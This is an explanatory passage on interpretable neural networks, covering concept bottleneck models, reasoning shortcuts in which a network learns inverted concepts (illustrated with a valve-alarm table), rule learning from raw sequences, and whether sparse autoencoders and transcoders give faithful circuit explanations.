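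For yes/no inputs, the product x1x2 is "x1 and x2". Its matrix has ½ in the two places for the pair x1 and x2, and 0 elsewhere, so someone who reads the entries can see the rule directly. The standard way to simplify larger matrices is to split them into independent directions, which here gives

x1x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

This is equally exact, but neither part is the rule. The matrix also doesn't determine which hidden units compute it, as with the squaring units discussed earlier. The simple description covers only one layer. Ten bilinear layers in a row can multiply up to 1,024 inputs together, so analysing a deep network still requires tracing connections between layers.

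### When the conditions have to be learned

With medical records or game boards, someone has already chosen meaningful inputs. Ji and colleagues point out that single pixels usually have no meaning on their own. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes whether many conditions about its pixels are true, but not what it shows. A useful rule about pictures needs conditions such as "has striped wings", and part of the network has to learn to recognise them.

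A concept bottleneck works in two stages. One part of the network turns the input into scores for named concepts, and another predicts the answer from these scores alone. Designers usually use human labels to train each score to match its concept. They can train the two parts separately, one after the other, or together. A person can correct a score and see how the answer changes. The labels are expensive, and a list of concepts may leave out something the task needs.

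A named score can carry more information than its name describes. For example, a network might score "has wings" at 0.9 for seabirds and 0.6 for songbirds. Both scores mean yes, but the second stage could use a cut-off of 0.75 to tell the two kinds of bird apart. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 prevents this, but it also removes any information about the network's confidence.

Language models can have concept bottlenecks too. The survey by Ji and colleagues lists CB-LLM, which scores concepts by similarity and doesn't need human concept labels, and CB-pLM, a protein language model that combines labelled concepts with an unnamed part. The unnamed part can supply information that the named concepts lack, but a person reading only the named concepts won't see all the reasons for an answer. Ji and colleagues still treat language models with readable internal reasoning as a goal for future research.

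### A correct rule over the wrong concepts

Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two valves is open. A network receives a photograph of each valve, classifies the valve as open or closed, and applies this rule, which its designers have built in. The training labels record only whether the alarm should sound. Now suppose the network has learned the concept backwards, outputting 1 for a closed valve and 0 for an open one.

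| Valve A | Valve B | Correct concepts | Inverted concepts | "Exactly one open" with either set | "Both open" with inverted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Closed | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Closed | Open | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Yes | No |
| Open | Closed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes | No |
| Open | Open | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No | No (wrong) |

The network has the right rule and makes no mistakes on its task, but it assigns the wrong concepts to every photograph. This error, called a reasoning shortcut, does no harm until someone uses the same concepts in another rule, such as "both valves are open", or relies on the network's description of a photograph.

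Whether the data rule out a shortcut depends on the rule. If the alarm should sound only when both valves are open, and the designers build in that rule, inverted concepts lead to mistakes and training can correct them. But if the network also has to learn the rule, it can learn inverted concepts together with "neither valve is open", which always gives the same answer as correct concepts with "both valves are open". Both rules have two literals, so a preference for shorter rules doesn't favor the correct one.

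A single labelled photograph would be enough to fix the names, if the network uses the same recogniser for both valves and treats all open valves alike. Concepts with more values need more labels. If a network recognises the ten digits and learns a rule about them, it can assign the names in 3,628,800 ways and adjust the rule to match. Labels for nine of the digits are enough to fix all ten names, as long as the network distinguishes all ten digits.

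Some tasks don't require the network to distinguish every value of a concept. If the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is even, the network can treat 2, 4, 6, 8 and 0 as the same digit and still answer every question correctly. So even unlimited task data can't determine both the concept and the rule unless any two values of the concept lead to different answers in some case. Without labels for the values, the network could also give them different names. Even when the data is enough to determine the concept and the rule, gradient descent could still fail to find them.

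### Rules from raw sequences

Many systems that learn rules from pictures or other raw data avoid this problem by starting with a recogniser trained on labelled concepts. Gao, Inoue and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs*, call this label leakage, because information about the concepts enters through the labels. Their Neural Rule Learner has to find its own conditions, and uses only labels for the final answer. It works in five steps:

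1. Cut each sequence into overlapping pieces of equal length.
2. Use an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, to give each piece a short numerical code.
3. Group pieces with similar codes into a fixed number of clusters, called patterns.
4. Divide the sequence into regions and note in which region each piece starts.
5. Learn rules such as "pattern 3 occurs in region 1 and pattern 5 occurs in region 4".

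A sequence of 100 measurements contains 91 pieces of length ten. With five patterns and four regions, the rules can use 20 combinations of a pattern and a region. After pre-training the clustering, Gao and colleagues train it together with the rules, so errors in the final answer can change which pieces count as the same pattern. The "or" that joins the rules uses the same formula as CFRule.

A person understands "pattern 3" by looking at the pieces in that cluster, which might show a steady rise. Renaming the patterns does no harm here, because they have no names before training. But the clusters may not match real causes. The designers choose the number of patterns, so two different kinds of rise could end up in the same cluster. The regions are also rather arbitrary. If a new region starts at measurement 25, moving a pattern from 24 to 25 changes the condition, even if the shift is meaningless.

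Gao and colleagues also apply the method to pictures by laying out the pixels in one sequence. In a picture 28 pixels wide, vertical neighbours are then 28 positions apart, so a piece of length ten can't contain both. The resulting rules may classify pictures well, but their conditions describe horizontal strips rather than objects.

### Circuits, explanations after training, or built-in rules

The best argument for explaining networks after training is that people want to understand the models they actually use. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse transformers ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones, so a method that works only on sparse models would leave the most capable systems unexplained. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the paper's lead author calls the need to train a special model a downside that the team accepts because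 the resulting circuits are so clean.

Ordinary models may also be easier to read than is often assumed. Researchers often analyse them with sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a small number of active features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the original hidden units describe this activity just as sparsely, and used those units to trace circuits in ordinary language models. If whole circuits can be read and tested this way, it may not matter much that no single unit has a rule.

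*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how researchers test such explanations. The researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and change the parts to see whether the network responds as predicted. If it doesn't, they revise the explanation and try again.

Those who prefer built-in readability can reply that an explanation may match a network's behaviour and still misdescribe how it works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean network whose workings are known. A transcoder is an extra network that imitates part of the original using sparse features. In these experiments, it could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations. For example, a network might first compute "x1 and x2" and then combine the result with x3. An explanation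 that goes straight from the three inputs to the answer would give the right answer on every input, but it wouldn't predict the effect of changing the intermediate result.

Korznikov and colleagues tested these tools on their sparse transformer, which processes language. They knew which eight units were on at any time, and they gave the tools the correct total number of features and the correct number of active ones. They then compared each unit's output weights with the closest feature the tools found, using a similarity score on which 1 means the directions match exactly. The average was 0.71 for transcoders and 0.47 for sparse autoencoders. Explanations of ordinary networks could be even less accurate, because nobody knows the right number of features for those networks.

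Attaching a rule to each feature after training doesn't fully explain the network. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data*, trained a network whose answer is a weighted sum of sparse features, then found a rule for the cases that activate each feature strongly. On the adult income data, the network was 82.3% accurate, compared with 84.3% for XGBoost. The rules covered between 61% and 100% of the cases they were meant to describe. Two features have nearly the same rule, a capital gain above about 22,588, but at equal activation one pushes the answer towards a high income about six times as strongly as the other. The rules therefore omit something that affects the network's answer, although Elhadri and colleagues call the network fully interpretable.

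The two approaches can also work together. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse transformer alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity between the two. In the sparse model, they found the channel that represents the kind of quotation mark and changed its value from double to single. When they used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a similar test on whether a line of code should end with a colon. These are only two examples from small four-layer models, but they test a readable explanation on a network that wasn't designed to be readable.
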